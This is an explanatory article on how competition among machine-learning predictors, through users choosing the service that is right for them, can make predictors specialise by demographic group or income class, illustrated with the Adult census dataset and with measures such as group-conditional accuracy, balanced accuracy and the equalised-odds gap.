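# How competition between predictors can produce unequal accuracy across demographic groups, and how to measure it

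## What are competing predictors, and what does accuracy by group mean?

A predictor, in machine learning, is a trained model that takes facts about a person, called features, and outputs a label, such as "will repay" or "will default". A developer makes a predictor by running a learning algorithm on training data, which are records of people whose features and true labels the developer already has. The algorithm can learn only the patterns in those records, so what it learns depends on whom they describe.

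Predictors compete when several firms offer the same kind of prediction to the same population. A firm that wins a customer gains revenue and often a training record, because it sees how that customer's case turns out. It then retrains its model on data from the customers it has won. Competition alone might therefore open a gap in accuracy between demographic groups (sets of people who share an attribute such as sex, race or age), even if no firm intends to favour anyone.

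### A running case: who earns more than $50,000?

For example, several services could each use a person's answers to a census survey to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The features include age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The label is "high earner" for people above the line and "low earner" for everyone else. People know their own incomes, so the task is a stand-in for decisions that depend on income. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) uses it to represent a card company deciding whom to offer a premium credit card. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) uses it to imitate a bank's assessment of loan applicants.

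The Adult dataset contains real records for this case. Its official page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 people with 14 features each, all over 16 and with some income and working hours. The page gives the source only as the "1994 Census database". In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to the 1994 Current Population Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to estimate unemployment. They also counted more than three hundred papers on algorithmic fairness that use the dataset.

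The dataset has about twice as many men as women. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count 32,650 men and 16,192 women, so women make up 33.1% of the records. The imbalance is greater among high earners. *FairTest* (2015) reports that 89% of the women and 70% of the men in the full dataset are low earners, so about 11% of women and 30% of men are high earners. Many researchers drop the records with missing values, but this barely changes the shares. For the 45,222 records that remain, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report 11% and 31% in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*.

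The $50,000 cut-off was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. Ding and colleagues place it at the 76th percentile of individual income overall and the 89th among women. They rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes, varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000, and found that both accuracy and the size of fairness violations changed a good deal. Results on Adult therefore depend partly on the cut-off. The data are also old, and CDEI warns that the demographic patterns of 1994 may well no longer hold. Ding and colleagues built replacements from newer surveys, including an income task with 1,664,500 records from 2018. Adult still matters for competing predictors because Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used it to simulate a market in *Competing AI*.

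### How users choose, and who gets the data

Yelp and Tripadvisor, for example, both use machine learning to recommend restaurants. Diners are more likely to use the site they expect to give better recommendations, and many then review the restaurant there. Each review becomes training data for that site but not for its competitor.

In lending, where the stakes are higher, each lender predicts which applicants will repay. Stanford HAI's *When Algorithms Compete, Who Wins?* (2020), an article based on interviews with Ginart and a co-author, describes a hypothetical bank that has a lot of data on people over 45 and so judges them well. Applicants from other groups who would have repaid, but whom the bank misjudges, go to a rival, and the bank's data become even more concentrated on people over 45. The article does not name a real bank where this has happened.

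This loop is called competitive selection. Users choose among predictors and are more likely to choose one that predicts correctly for them, and the chosen predictor receives their data. In the census case, each service predicts whether an arriving person is a "high earner" or a "low earner". The person picks a service, and only that service adds the person's features and true label to its training data. It then retrains before the next person arrives.

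Ginart and colleagues assume that users have side information, such as past experience, from which they can judge which predictor is likely to be right without already knowing the answer. A diner, for example, can judge from their last few dinners. The quality of this information varies from market to market. If users have none, they choose at random, so a predictor's accuracy doesn't affect who chooses it and the loop can't operate.

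*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which 85.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Gemini, so most must have used both. Yet 58.2% named ChatGPT as their main assistant and only 25.4% named Gemini. These figures are good evidence that people try several AI services and settle on one, but no evidence that they settle on the one that is most often right for them, as competitive selection requires.

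*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) describes a market of this kind in which any number of learners serve a single population. The paper scores each model by a loss, a number for how far off a prediction was, whereas Ginart and colleagues' classification experiments count each prediction as right or wrong.

### Who does the choosing

"Competition between predictors" covers at least three arrangements, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

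Competitive selection describes situations like that of review sites, where the person a model makes predictions about also chooses the model. That person is harmed by a bad recommendation and can leave the site.

Often, though, an institution chooses the predictor for the person. Ginart and colleagues mention companies that compete to sell machine-learning tools to other firms. An employer might buy such a tool to screen applicants, or a court might buy one to predict who will skip bail. The applicant or defendant has no say over the vendor. The buyer notices the errors that hurt it, and may be satisfied with a tool that is accurate overall but inaccurate for a small group. Data collection may also differ, since a vendor that wins a contract could receive records on everyone the institution handles, including the people for whom its predictions are wrong.

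In other settings, several firms each decide about the same person, as when three banks score one loan application or ten employers screen one CV. The applicant can pick only among the firms that said yes, so choice depends less on accuracy. Someone who will repay a loan needs a lender that predicts correctly, but someone who will default wants a loan just as much and gets it from a lender that predicts wrongly. Lenders also observe repayment only for the people they lend to. So lending, a common example in the literature on competing predictors, fits competitive selection fairly well for creditworthy applicants and badly for the rest.

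### Three accuracies from one table

Saying that a predictor is better for one group than for another requires a definition of "better". Y is a person's true label, Ŷ is the label the predictor outputs, and G is the person's group. P(A | B) is the probability of A among the cases where B holds.

- Population accuracy is P(Ŷ = Y), the chance that the predictor is right about a person drawn at random from everyone.
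- Class-conditional accuracy is P(Ŷ = y | Y = y), the share of people with true label y whom the predictor labels correctly.
- Group-conditional accuracy is P(Ŷ = Y | G = g), the share of people in group g whom the predictor labels correctly.

Population accuracy covers everyone, including people who never use the service. A firm that tests its model only on its own customers will probably overestimate its population accuracy, because customers tend to choose services that predict correctly for them.

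All three can come from a single table of counts. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) trained a logistic regression on Adult and tested it on the 16,281 records that the dataset sets aside for testing. A logistic regression is a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. This one had no competitors and did not yet include the bias correction that the paper proposes.

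| | Predicted low earner | Predicted high earner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low earners | 4,711 | 120 | 4,831 |
| Women, high earners | 265 | 325 | 590 |
| Men, low earners | 6,907 | 697 | 7,604 |
| Men, high earners | 1,194 | 2,062 | 3,256 |

The model is right about 4,711 + 325 women and 6,907 + 2,062 men. That is 14,005 of 16,281 people, a population accuracy of 86.0%.

To measure class-conditional accuracy, we pool the sexes and split the records by true label. The logistic regression model correctly labels 11,618 of 12,435 low earners (93.4%), but only 2,387 of 3,846 high earners (62.1%). Besse and colleagues tried four types of model on Adult, and all four were clearly more accurate for low earners, who make up about three quarters of the records.

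Group-conditional accuracy here is calculated separately for women and men, with the labels pooled. The model's predictions are correct for 5,036 of 5,421 women (92.9%) and 8,969 of 10,860 men (82.6%).

The ten-point lead in accuracy for women comes mostly from where the $50,000 line falls, rather than from the model serving women better. A predictor that labels everybody a low earner would be correct for 89.1% of women and 70.0% of men in the same records. The logistic regression improves on that by less than four points for women and more than twelve for men. Ding and colleagues, whose own logistic regression scored 92.7% on women and 85% overall, give the same explanation. They add that the gap runs in an unusual direction, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

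*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two fairness conditions that recur throughout the field. They avoid part of this problem by comparing people across groups who deserve the same decision. Equal opportunity requires that people who deserve a positive decision receive it at the same rate in each group. Equalised odds also requires that people who do not deserve a positive decision receive it at the same rate in each group. In the paper's loan example, people who would repay the loan should have the same chance of getting it, whichever group they belong to.

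Suppose a bank lent to everyone the logistic regression labels a high earner, and that the actual high earners are the people who deserve loans. It would approve 325 of the 590 deserving women, or 55.1%, and 2,062 of the 3,256 deserving men, or 63.3%. This eight-point gap violates equal opportunity. The bank would also approve 9.2% of the low-earning men but only 2.5% of the low-earning women, so equalised odds fails too. Although the model is more accurate for women overall, it misses a larger share of the women who qualify than of the men who do.

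A predictor can also satisfy equalised odds while its accuracy is unequal. The useless predictor satisfies equalised odds perfectly because it approves nobody of either sex, but its accuracy differs between the sexes by 19 points. A claim that a predictor "favours" men or women means little unless we know which of these quantities it refers to.

All the gaps in the table arose without competition. The data and the cut-off can produce a gap on their own, so a difference in accuracy between men and women in a real market would not by itself show that competition had an effect. Stronger evidence would be services that start with the same learning algorithm and small random samples of the same population, then diverge as they win different users, until one is more accurate than its rivals for men and another for women. Ginart and colleagues saw this happen among eight simulated predictors on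 Adult.

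## How does competition make a predictor better for one group than for another?

Ginart and colleagues did not design any of their simulated predictors to favour a particular group. The predictors start with small samples, so they differ slightly by chance, and users' choices then amplify the differences. Ginart told Stanford HAI that the key insight was that feedback between competitors produces specialisation without any business choosing an age group or demographic to serve. This evidence comes from simulations in which some of the records describe real people, but a formula determines which predictor each of them uses.

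### One round of competition

Before the competition starts, each predictor receives its own seed data, a small random sample of the population that Ginart and colleagues compare to data from a pilot. The simulation then runs thousands of rounds of competitive selection. In each round, every predictor labels the same randomly drawn person, and the person chooses one predictor. Only that predictor receives the person's record, including the features, and retrains.

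The person's choice follows the softmax rule, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities. Let qᵢ be 1 if predictor i is right about the person and 0 if it is wrong. With k predictors, the chance that the person chooses predictor i is

P(i) = exp(α·qᵢ) / [exp(α·q₁) + … + exp(α·qₖ)]

Here α is user selectivity, which measures how strongly users favour a correct predictor. A right predictor has a weight of e^α and a wrong one has a weight of 1. A user is therefore e^α times as likely to choose a given right predictor as a given wrong one. Suppose there are four predictors and only one is right:

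| User selectivity (α) | Weight of a right predictor (e^α) | Chance of choosing the right predictor | Chance of choosing each wrong predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 71% | 9.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.9% | 0.03% |

A predictor also gains most from being right about the people its rivals get wrong. At α = 2, if only one of the four predictors is right, it wins the user 71% of the time. If three are right, each of them wins 32% of the time, and if all four are right, each wins 25%.

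The rule leaves out loyalty and reputation, and in the main experiments every user has the same α. Ginart and colleagues also drew each user's α from a standard normal distribution, and report highly similar results. This is surprising because that distribution is centred on zero, so about half of the users would have a negative α and lean towards predictors that are wrong.

Real services may also collect data differently. Some users leave no review, and a service may know the features of people who went to a competitor. Ginart and colleagues leave both variations for later work. Full retraining is a simplification too. In *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (2024), the chosen service takes a single step of gradient descent, adjusting its model slightly to reduce the error on the user who has just arrived.

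### How a small lead grows

Suppose two predictors, A and B, compete for equal numbers of men and women. Because of chance variation in the seed data, A is right for 80% of men and 60% of women, while B is right for 60% of men and 80% of women. Both have a population accuracy of 70%. Their errors are independent, so B is equally likely to be wrong about a person whether or not A is.

At α = 2, a user for whom only one predictor is right chooses it 88% of the time. A's chance of winning a user therefore depends on which of four situations the user is in:

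| Which predictor is right | Share of men | Share of women | A's chance of winning the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 32% | 12% | 88% |
| Both | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| Neither | 8% | 8% | 50% |
| Only B | 12% | 32% | 12% |

Multiplying each share by A's chance and adding the results gives A 57.6% of the men and 42.4% of the women. A's next batch of records is therefore about 58% male, although half of the users are women and nobody chose A because of their sex. B's next batch is about 58% female.

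A short formula gives the same result. If A is right for a share a of men and B for a share b, then A wins a share of the men equal to

1/2 + (a − b)(s − 1/2)

where s is the chance that a user chooses the right predictor when only one of the two is right. With a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and s = 0.88, this comes to 0.576. Only the difference in accuracy matters, so the batch would be 58% male even if the two predictors' errors were not independent. At α = 0, s is one half, and A wins half of the men however accurate it is.

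Suppose both predictors now retrain on the new records. If A moves to 85% accuracy for men and 55% for women, and B to the reverse, the difference in accuracy rises from 20 points to 30, and A's next batch is 61% male. If the difference reaches 40 points, the batch after that is 65% male. In this feedback loop, A's lead in accuracy for men attracts more men, and their records extend the lead. The loop has a limit because users sometimes choose the predictor that is less accurate for them. Even if A were right for every man and wrong for every woman, and B the reverse, A would attract only 88% of the men at α = 2.

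The increases in accuracy in this example are assumptions, and whether retraining widens the lead depends on the data. A learning algorithm reduces the average error over all its records. If the same survey answers point to different incomes for men and women, a model that isn't flexible enough to fit both patterns will fit the sex with more records better. Extra records of men also make the model less sensitive to chance patterns in a small sample of men. But if one rule fits both sexes and records are plentiful, a batch that is 58% male need not reduce accuracy for women much.

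*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which the same model is best for every group. Once every predictor uses that model, no group has a reason to prefer one predictor over another, and users may move between them at random.

More data also counteracts the loop. Every predictor improves as it accumulates records, and if users choose at random, chance differences in the seed data gradually stop mattering. A lead grows only if the skew in the new records outweighs this convergence.

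Group sizes also affect each predictor's training data. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men. If A and B had the same accuracies as before but competed for this population, A's next batch would be about 73% male and B's about 60% male, so B would still train mostly on men even though it is the better predictor for women.

### The winner collects evidence for its own predictions

Users choose a predictor based on whether it is right about them, and sex is not part of the choice rule. The market can therefore divide by any characteristic that separates the people a predictor gets right from the people it gets wrong. That characteristic may be membership in a demographic group, but it can just as easily be the true label.

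In the example, A is right for 70% of the population but for 87% of the people in its next batch. Most of its new records are therefore cases it already labels correctly, and the people whose records could have corrected its mistakes have mostly gone to B.

This filtering is strongest where the features don't determine the label. Suppose a group of people gave identical answers to the census survey, but only half of them are high earners. Predictor C labels everyone in the group "high earner", and predictor D labels everyone "low earner". At α = 2, C wins 88% of the high earners and 12% of the low earners, so 88% of C's new records from this group are high earners, and 88% of D's are low earners. Each predictor then retrains on data that support the label it already gave, even though that label is correct for only half the group.

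The split doesn't have to be even. If only 20% of these people were high earners, C would still win more high earners than low earners among them, and would keep labelling them "high earner". C does this whenever the true share of high earners is above 12%, and D keeps labelling them "low earner" whenever it is below 88%. Between those shares, both predictors keep their labels because each attracts mostly people who fit its own. Collecting more records in the same way doesn't help, because the sample is biased, not just small. James Zou, a co-author of the study, similarly told Stanford HAI that the effects appear however much data there is.

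Two services that predict income could therefore specialise in different income classes without any difference between men and women. C would become better at recognising high earners, and D at recognising low earners.

The argument relies on the strong assumption that people with identical features know something about their own case that isn't in the predictors' data, and use it to sort themselves in this way. Diners may well know more about their own tastes than a restaurant site's data shows. But if users judged a service only by how well it had served people with the same features, the high earners and low earners in the example would choose in the same way, and C's data would include the people it gets wrong. Specialisation by group could still happen, because men and women differ in a feature, but specialisation by class would be weaker.

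### Specialisation by class

Ginart and colleagues ran these competitions on the Adult, FashionMNIST and Postures datasets. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MoCap Hand Postures* (2016) describes Postures as 78,095 recordings of five hand postures, made by a motion-capture system that tracked markers on a glove.

The experiments used two main types of model. The first, a multi-layer perceptron, is a basic neural network that passes the features through layers of adjustable weights. The second, a nearest-neighbour model, stores its training records and labels a new case based on the labels of the most similar ones. An appendix adds logistic regression. All the predictors in a given competition are of the same type.

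Ginart and colleagues used very little seed data, roughly 1 to 100 records depending on the dataset, and ran roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. They give only orders of magnitude for both. A seed sample of only a few records can easily miss a whole class or group. Three random people from Adult, for example, would include no women about 30% of the time and no high earners a little under half of the time. Predictors can therefore start out very different by chance, which gives the loop larger differences to amplify than it would have between established firms with large datasets.

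The main experiment on classes used four predictors, with α at 0, 2 and 8. The results are shown as heatmaps, with a row for each class and a column for each predictor. A cell is red if the predictor is more accurate on that class than the average of the four, and blue if it is less accurate.

At α = 0, all the predictors were close to the average. As α rose, their class-conditional accuracies spread apart. The clearest case was neural networks on Postures at high α. One network specialised in the "stop" posture, another in "fist" and another in "fingers", and the fourth was split between "point" and "grab". All four performed poorly outside their specialities.

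This is good evidence that the choice rule can make predictors with identical learning algorithms diverge, because the predictors stayed similar when users chose at random. It provides little evidence about demographic groups, since the classes are gestures. Ginart and colleagues consider Postures especially suitable because each record comes from one individual, but only 12 people made all 78,095 recordings, an average of about 6,500 each, so the simulated "users" are mostly repeated recordings of the same people.

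### Men and women in the Adult data

The experiment that bears directly on demographic groups had eight neural networks compete on the Adult dataset. Its heatmap shows group-conditional accuracy, with one row for men and one for women. At α = 0, all eight predictors were close to the average for both sexes. As α increased, predictor 4 began to specialise in men, and eventually predictor 7 in women. The networks had the same design, and the choice rule did not use sex.

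Ginart and colleagues present this as an illustration of how competition could produce algorithms that specialise in demographic groups, and it should be treated as no more than that. They show the differences as colours, don't state the size of the gap in the text, and report no significance test. With eight predictors and two sexes, the heatmap has sixteen cells, and some will differ from the average by chance. The near-uniform result at α = 0 is some evidence that the differences aren't only chance. However, they don't mention repeated runs for this heatmap in the text or caption, whereas their graphs of population accuracy include standard errors from five runs. They name a code repository, tginart/competing-ai. Rerunning the competition many times with different seed data would show the typical gap and how much it varies.

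The heatmap's colours compare each predictor with its rivals on the same group. A red cell for men means that predictor 4 was more accurate for men than the average predictor was. A predictor whose colours "favour men" could still be right more often for women, because even without competitors, an ordinary model is about ten points more accurate for women on this dataset.

Specialisation by class could also produce the same pattern. Suppose that two predictors ignore sex completely. One labels people "high earner" readily, and is right for 85% of low earners and 80% of high earners of either sex. The other does so rarely, and is right for 96% of low earners and 45% of high earners. About 11% of the women and 30% of the men in Adult are high earners, so the accuracies by group are:

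| Predictor | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|
| Labels people "high earner" readily | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| Labels people "high earner" rarely | 90.4% | 80.7% |

In a heatmap, the first predictor would appear to specialize in men and the second in women, even though neither predicts differently for men and women with the same true label. The Adult heatmap pools high and low earners, so it can't show whether predictors 4 and 7 learned something about men and women or only came to favor different labels.

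Of the two hypothetical predictors, the one that looks like a specialist in women misses more than half of the high-earning women. If high earners were the people who deserved a loan, those women would do much better with the supposed specialist in men. A heatmap with four rows, one for each combination of sex and true label, would distinguish between the two explanations.

### What specialisation costs in population accuracy

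A predictor that specializes loses accuracy on the population as a whole. Ginart and colleagues measured this accuracy for each predictor and compared it with a no-competition baseline, in which the winner receives a random record instead of its user's. Raising α lowered population accuracy, whatever the number of predictors. This result is better supported than the Adult heatmap because the graphs cover all three datasets and both main types of model, with five runs each. The text describes the trend but doesn't give the size of the fall.

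The fall was largest with an intermediate number of predictors. With a single predictor, users have no choice, so their selectivity makes no difference. With very many predictors, each one wins few users, because the total number of rounds is fixed. In a competition of 10,000 rounds, for example, two predictors would win an average of 5,000 records each, but a hundred would win an average of only 100 each. If each of the hundred had started with 100 random records, half of its training data would still be an unbiased sample, so the selected records would have less influence and the predictor would stay closer to the baseline.

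Predictors in a crowded market may still be inaccurate, because they have so little data that they may be poor even without competition. The graphs show only how much accuracy competition removes, not how the number of predictors affects the accuracy that users receive.

Ginart and colleagues note that the loss could hurt a company that later tries to win users from the whole population. The company might not notice the loss in its own users' records. Predictor A, for example, was correct for 87% of the people who chose it but only 70% of everyone.

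A second set of simulations used returning users instead of one-off users. Several recommenders compete to suggest items, such as films. In each of 200,000 rounds, a random user picks a recommender and receives one suggestion, and only that recommender receives data on whether the user accepted it. Users track how good each recommender's past suggestions were, and balance trying different recommenders against returning to the best one so far. They therefore learn from experience which recommender to choose, without needing side information.

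Performance for a randomly chosen user fell here too. This addresses one objection to the softmax rule, that real users couldn't tell which predictor is right before choosing. But it gives no evidence about demographic groups, because Ginart and colleagues generated the users' tastes at random.

### Later simulations

Few later simulations of competition use groups of people. The closest is by Dean and colleagues, who used 2018 California census data to predict people's daily commute times. They divided the population into six racial groups, ranging from 1.2% to 61% of the total, and had three learners compete for these groups. Each learner used a linear model with features including education, income and mode of transport.

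At the start, each group was spread almost evenly over the three learners. In each round, some members of each group moved towards the learners with the lowest average error for that group, and the learners then updated their models to fit the people they had. The simulation ended in a segmented market, with each racial group using only one learner. With six groups and three learners, at least one learner served more than one group.

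This supports part of the argument, because the learners started almost equal and a slight disturbance was enough to separate them. In a companion simulation with three artificial groups and two learners, three different disturbances led to three different divisions of the market, so chance differences at the start can decide which groups end up with the same learner. The racial division is weaker evidence, because Dean and colleagues built it into the choice rule. Each racial group moves according to its own average error, so its members all respond to the same signal. In the Adult simulation, by contrast, each person chooses according to whether a predictor is right about them, so any pattern by sex comes from those individual choices.

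*Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users* (2023) also simulates several services on census data and reports their errors by demographic group, including by sex. It compares ways of setting up the services before users start choosing, so it is relevant to reducing a gap in accuracy between groups, but it doesn't test whether competition created the gap.

Competing learners can also specialise in groups that aren't demographic. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026), learners competed on six kinds of data, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and urban traffic. Only the best learner in each round had its successes reinforced. The groups were conditions such as rising and falling markets, and no users chose between the learners. Li measured specialisation on a scale from 0, for a learner whose record is spread evenly over all conditions,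 to 1, for a learner devoted to a single condition. The average was 0.75 when learners received a bonus for success in their preferred condition. Without the bonus, it was still above 0.30 in every domain, compared with about 0.13 for a random baseline. The result suggests that rewarding only the winner can produce specialists in many settings, but it isn't evidence about demographic groups such as men and women.

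*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* is closer to this question because its data describe people. Five learners predict whether each of 38,221 people in the 2018 census data for Alabama has a job. The paper sorts these people into clusters with similar features, such as age, education and marital status, and gives each cluster a preferred learner. Some people follow that preference out of habit, while the rest choose the learner with the smallest error for them.

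When 70% of choices followed habit, one learner ended up with an accuracy of only about 60% on the whole population, roughly 18 points below a model trained on everyone's data. Most of the sorting in that case came from fixed habits rather than from users seeking accuracy. But large gaps also appeared when only 30% of choices followed habit and the learners started from random models, so learners can do badly on people outside their own user base even when habit doesn't dominate. The clusters depend on features such as age and marital status, so they may overlap with demographic groups, but the paper's results are for clusters and the whole population, not for men and women or for racial groups.

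## How is the disparity measured?

To compare competing predictors, we need the accuracy of each one for each group, measured on the same people. These figures fit in a table with one row per group and one column per predictor. The entry for predictor j and group g is its group-conditional accuracy:

Q(j, g) = P(Ŷⱼ = Y | G = g)

Here Ŷⱼ is the label that predictor j outputs. The rows can also be true labels, such as "high earner" and "low earner", in which case each entry is a class-conditional accuracy.

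The people tested should be a random sample of the whole population, not a predictor's own users. This is easy in a simulation. In *Competition over data*, Kwon, Ginart and Zou (2022) set aside 5,000 records from the Adult dataset before the competition began and later tested all 18 predictors on 3,000 of them. In a real market, a firm can test only its own predictor unless it can query its rivals' models.

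The figures below are invented. They describe three predictors and three age groups, each with the same share of high earners.

| | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 90% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| 35 to 59 | 82% | 91% | 79% | 84% |
| 60 and over | 62% | 60% | 61% | 61% |

### The difference-from-average score

The colours in the published heatmaps stand for differences from the row average, not for these accuracies. Kwon and colleagues write the difference for classes, and the version for groups is

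D(j, g) = Q(j, g) − [Q(1, g) + … + Q(k, g)] / k

where k is the number of predictors. In the example, the scores in percentage points are:

| | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | +6 | −4 | −2 |
| 35 to 59 | −2 | +7 | −5 |
| 60 and over | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Subtracting the average removes the effect of how hard a group is to predict and leaves the differences between predictors. High accuracy is easier to reach for women on the Adult dataset, so a heatmap of raw accuracy would probably show nearly every predictor doing better for them.

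It also removes the effect of errors in the test labels, as long as they limit every predictor's accuracy equally. Kwon and colleagues gave 30% of the records random labels, in the test data as well as the training data. If each random label was equally likely to be either class, about 36% of the people marked "high earner" in their Adult test data were actually low earners. Even a predictor that classified everyone's true income correctly would score only 64% on the high-earner class and 95% on the low-earner class. These limits make the raw accuracies hard to interpret, but they are the same for all 18 predictors.

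However, the score doesn't show when every predictor is inaccurate for a group. In the example, predictions for people aged 60 and over are the worst by about 20 points, yet their row in a heatmap would be almost white. White means that the predictors are equally accurate for a group, even if that accuracy is low.

The scores in each row also add up to zero, so if the predictors' accuracies on a group differ even slightly, at least one predictor will score above average and look like a specialist in the heatmap. Because each predictor's own accuracy is included in the average, its score understates its lead over its rivals. With two predictors, a lead of 10 points appears as +5 and −5.

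### Four ways to summarise the table

A single number can summarise a row or a column, but different numbers answer different questions.

| Summary | How to calculate it | Result in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | Highest minus lowest accuracy in a predictor's column | 28, 31 and 21 points for predictors 1, 2 and 3 | Is this predictor better for some groups than for others? |
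| Spread across predictors | Highest minus lowest accuracy in a group's row | 10, 12 and 2 points, from youngest to oldest | How much does it matter which predictor this group uses? |
| Best available accuracy | Highest accuracy in a group's row | 90%, 91% and 62%, from youngest to oldest | How good is the best single predictor for this group? |
| Worst-group accuracy | Lowest accuracy in a predictor's column | 62%, 60% and 61% for predictors 1, 2 and 3 | How good is this predictor for the group it serves worst? |

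The usual measure of disparity is the gap in accuracy between groups, but a small gap doesn't always mean a predictor is good. Predictor 3 has the smallest gap, yet it isn't the best choice for anyone. Its gap is smaller than predictor 1's because it is less accurate for people under 35, and it is no more accurate for people aged 60 and over.

A gap can shrink while accuracy falls in real data too. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested a correction for unequal error rates on four prediction tasks from US census surveys. The correction narrowed the gap between race-by-sex groups by 8.7 points, but it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both in the population as a whole and in the worst-off group. Audits should therefore always report a gap alongside the accuracies used to calculate it.

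The spread across predictors is the most direct measure of specialisation, although some spread also arises by chance.

Best available accuracy can be equal across groups even when every predictor has a large gap. In the earlier example, one predictor is right for 80% of men and 60% of women, and the other is the reverse. Both have a gap of 20 points, but the best available accuracy is 80% for each sex, and both sexes would receive it if all the men used the first predictor and all the women used the second. In the age example, the oldest people can't escape the disparity by switching, because their best option is right only 62% of the time. The accuracy people actually receive depends on how each person chooses, so it may be higher or lower than the best available accuracy.

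Kwon and colleagues also use a measure of disagreement that can be calculated without group membership or true labels. For each person, they take the share pᵢ of predictors that output label i, calculate −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and average this value over everyone. With two labels, the average is 0 if the predictors always agree and 0.69 if they always split evenly. At α = 4 on Adult it was 0.371, about what it would be if two of the 18 predictors disagreed with the rest about every person. The measure shows how varied the options are, but not which people benefit from the variety.

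### Why class and group must be crossed

The age groups in the example had equal shares of high earners, but in Adult the share is about 11% for women and 30% for men. Because of this difference, specialisation by income class can look like specialisation by sex.

Suppose predictor A correctly labels 98% of low earners and 30% of high earners, whichever their sex, and predictor B correctly labels 80% of each. If h is the share of high earners in a group, a predictor's accuracy for that group is

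(1 − h) × (accuracy for low earners) + h × (accuracy for high earners)

For A, this is 90.5% for women (0.89 × 98% + 0.11 × 30%) and 77.6% for men (0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 30%).

| | Predictor A | Predictor B | A's difference from average | B's difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90.5% | 80.0% | +5.3 points | −5.3 points |
| Men | 77.6% | 80.0% | −1.2 points | +1.2 points |

A does better than B in any group with fewer than about 26% high earners, whatever else the group's members have in common. It would therefore appear to specialize in women, but also in students or part-time workers, for example.

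The cure is to give each combination of class and group its own row:

| | Predictor A | Predictor B | A's difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low earners | 98% | 80% | +9 points |
| Women, high earners | 30% | 80% | −25 points |
| Men, low earners | 98% | 80% | +9 points |
| Men, high earners | 30% | 80% | −25 points |

The scores for women and men are now identical within each class, so A specialises in low earners. The table also shows that A misses 70% of the high-earning women. They make up only 11% of the women, so these errors have little effect on A's accuracy of 90.5%.

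Whether a woman should prefer A depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Among 1,000 women, A would miss 77 of the 110 high earners and wrongly label about 18 low earners as high earners. B would miss only 22 high earners but wrongly label 178 low earners. A makes fewer than half as many errors as B, but B is the better predictor for women if missing a high earner is more than about three times as harmful as wrongly labelling a low earner.

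*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) describes a real model with the same fault as A. The study tested several versions of a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die, using 4,400 hospital stays, 11.2% of which ended in death. One version, trained with extra weight on some records in an attempt to make it fairer, had high accuracy and almost no false alarms, but in a typical run it recognised only about 15% to 45% of the deaths, depending on the patients' ethnic group. The original model and the other versions recognised roughly 70% to 96%.

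### Balanced accuracy and the equalised-odds gap

Balanced accuracy, one of two standard measures that summarize the crossed table, is the average of a group's two class-conditional accuracies, so rare and common classes count equally. For A it is (98% + 30%) / 2 = 64% for both sexes, and for B it is 80% for both. B therefore scores 16 percentage points higher for both sexes, although A appeared to have an advantage among women.

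The equalised-odds gap measures how far a predictor is from satisfying equalised odds. For each true label, an auditor subtracts the lowest group's rate of positive predictions from the highest group's. Tomar defines the gap as the larger of the two differences. If "high earner" is the positive label, the gap is zero for both A and B, so neither predictor favours a sex in this sense. But the gap doesn't show that A misses most of the high earners, and we need balanced accuracy or the table itself to see that.

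Balanced accuracy can mislead in its own way, because a group's advantage in one class can cancel its disadvantage in the other. The logistic regression that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell trained on Adult is an example:

| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 82.6% | Women 10.3 points ahead |
| Accuracy for low earners | 97.5% | 90.8% | Women 6.7 points ahead |
| Accuracy for high earners | 55.1% | 63.3% | Men 8.2 points ahead |
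| Balanced accuracy | 76.3% | 77.1% | Men 0.8 points ahead |

The model seems much better for women when measured by plain accuracy, but almost equally good for women and men when measured by balanced accuracy. The equalised-odds gap is 8.2 points, to the disadvantage of high-earning women.

The measure also changes who appears to lose from a correction. When Tomar measured the same correction by balanced accuracy, the loss fell from 13.3 points to 5.7 for the population and to 3.2 for the worst-off group. Tomar explains that a predictor scores higher on plain accuracy when it matches the share of positive labels in the data, and the correction had moved the model away from that share.

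Balanced accuracy treats every group as if half its members were high earners, which isn't realistic for Adult. Another option is to weight the classes in every group by their real shares of the population. With 24% high earners in both sexes, A would score about 82% for women and for men. *MESD* (2026) uses this approach to measure the stability of a model's explanations. It scores each combination of group and true label separately, then combines the scores with common weights.

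### What the published heatmaps leave open

Of the two published heatmaps for the Adult dataset, the one by Ginart and colleagues pools the income classes and the one by Kwon and colleagues pools the sexes, so neither breaks results down by both income class and sex.

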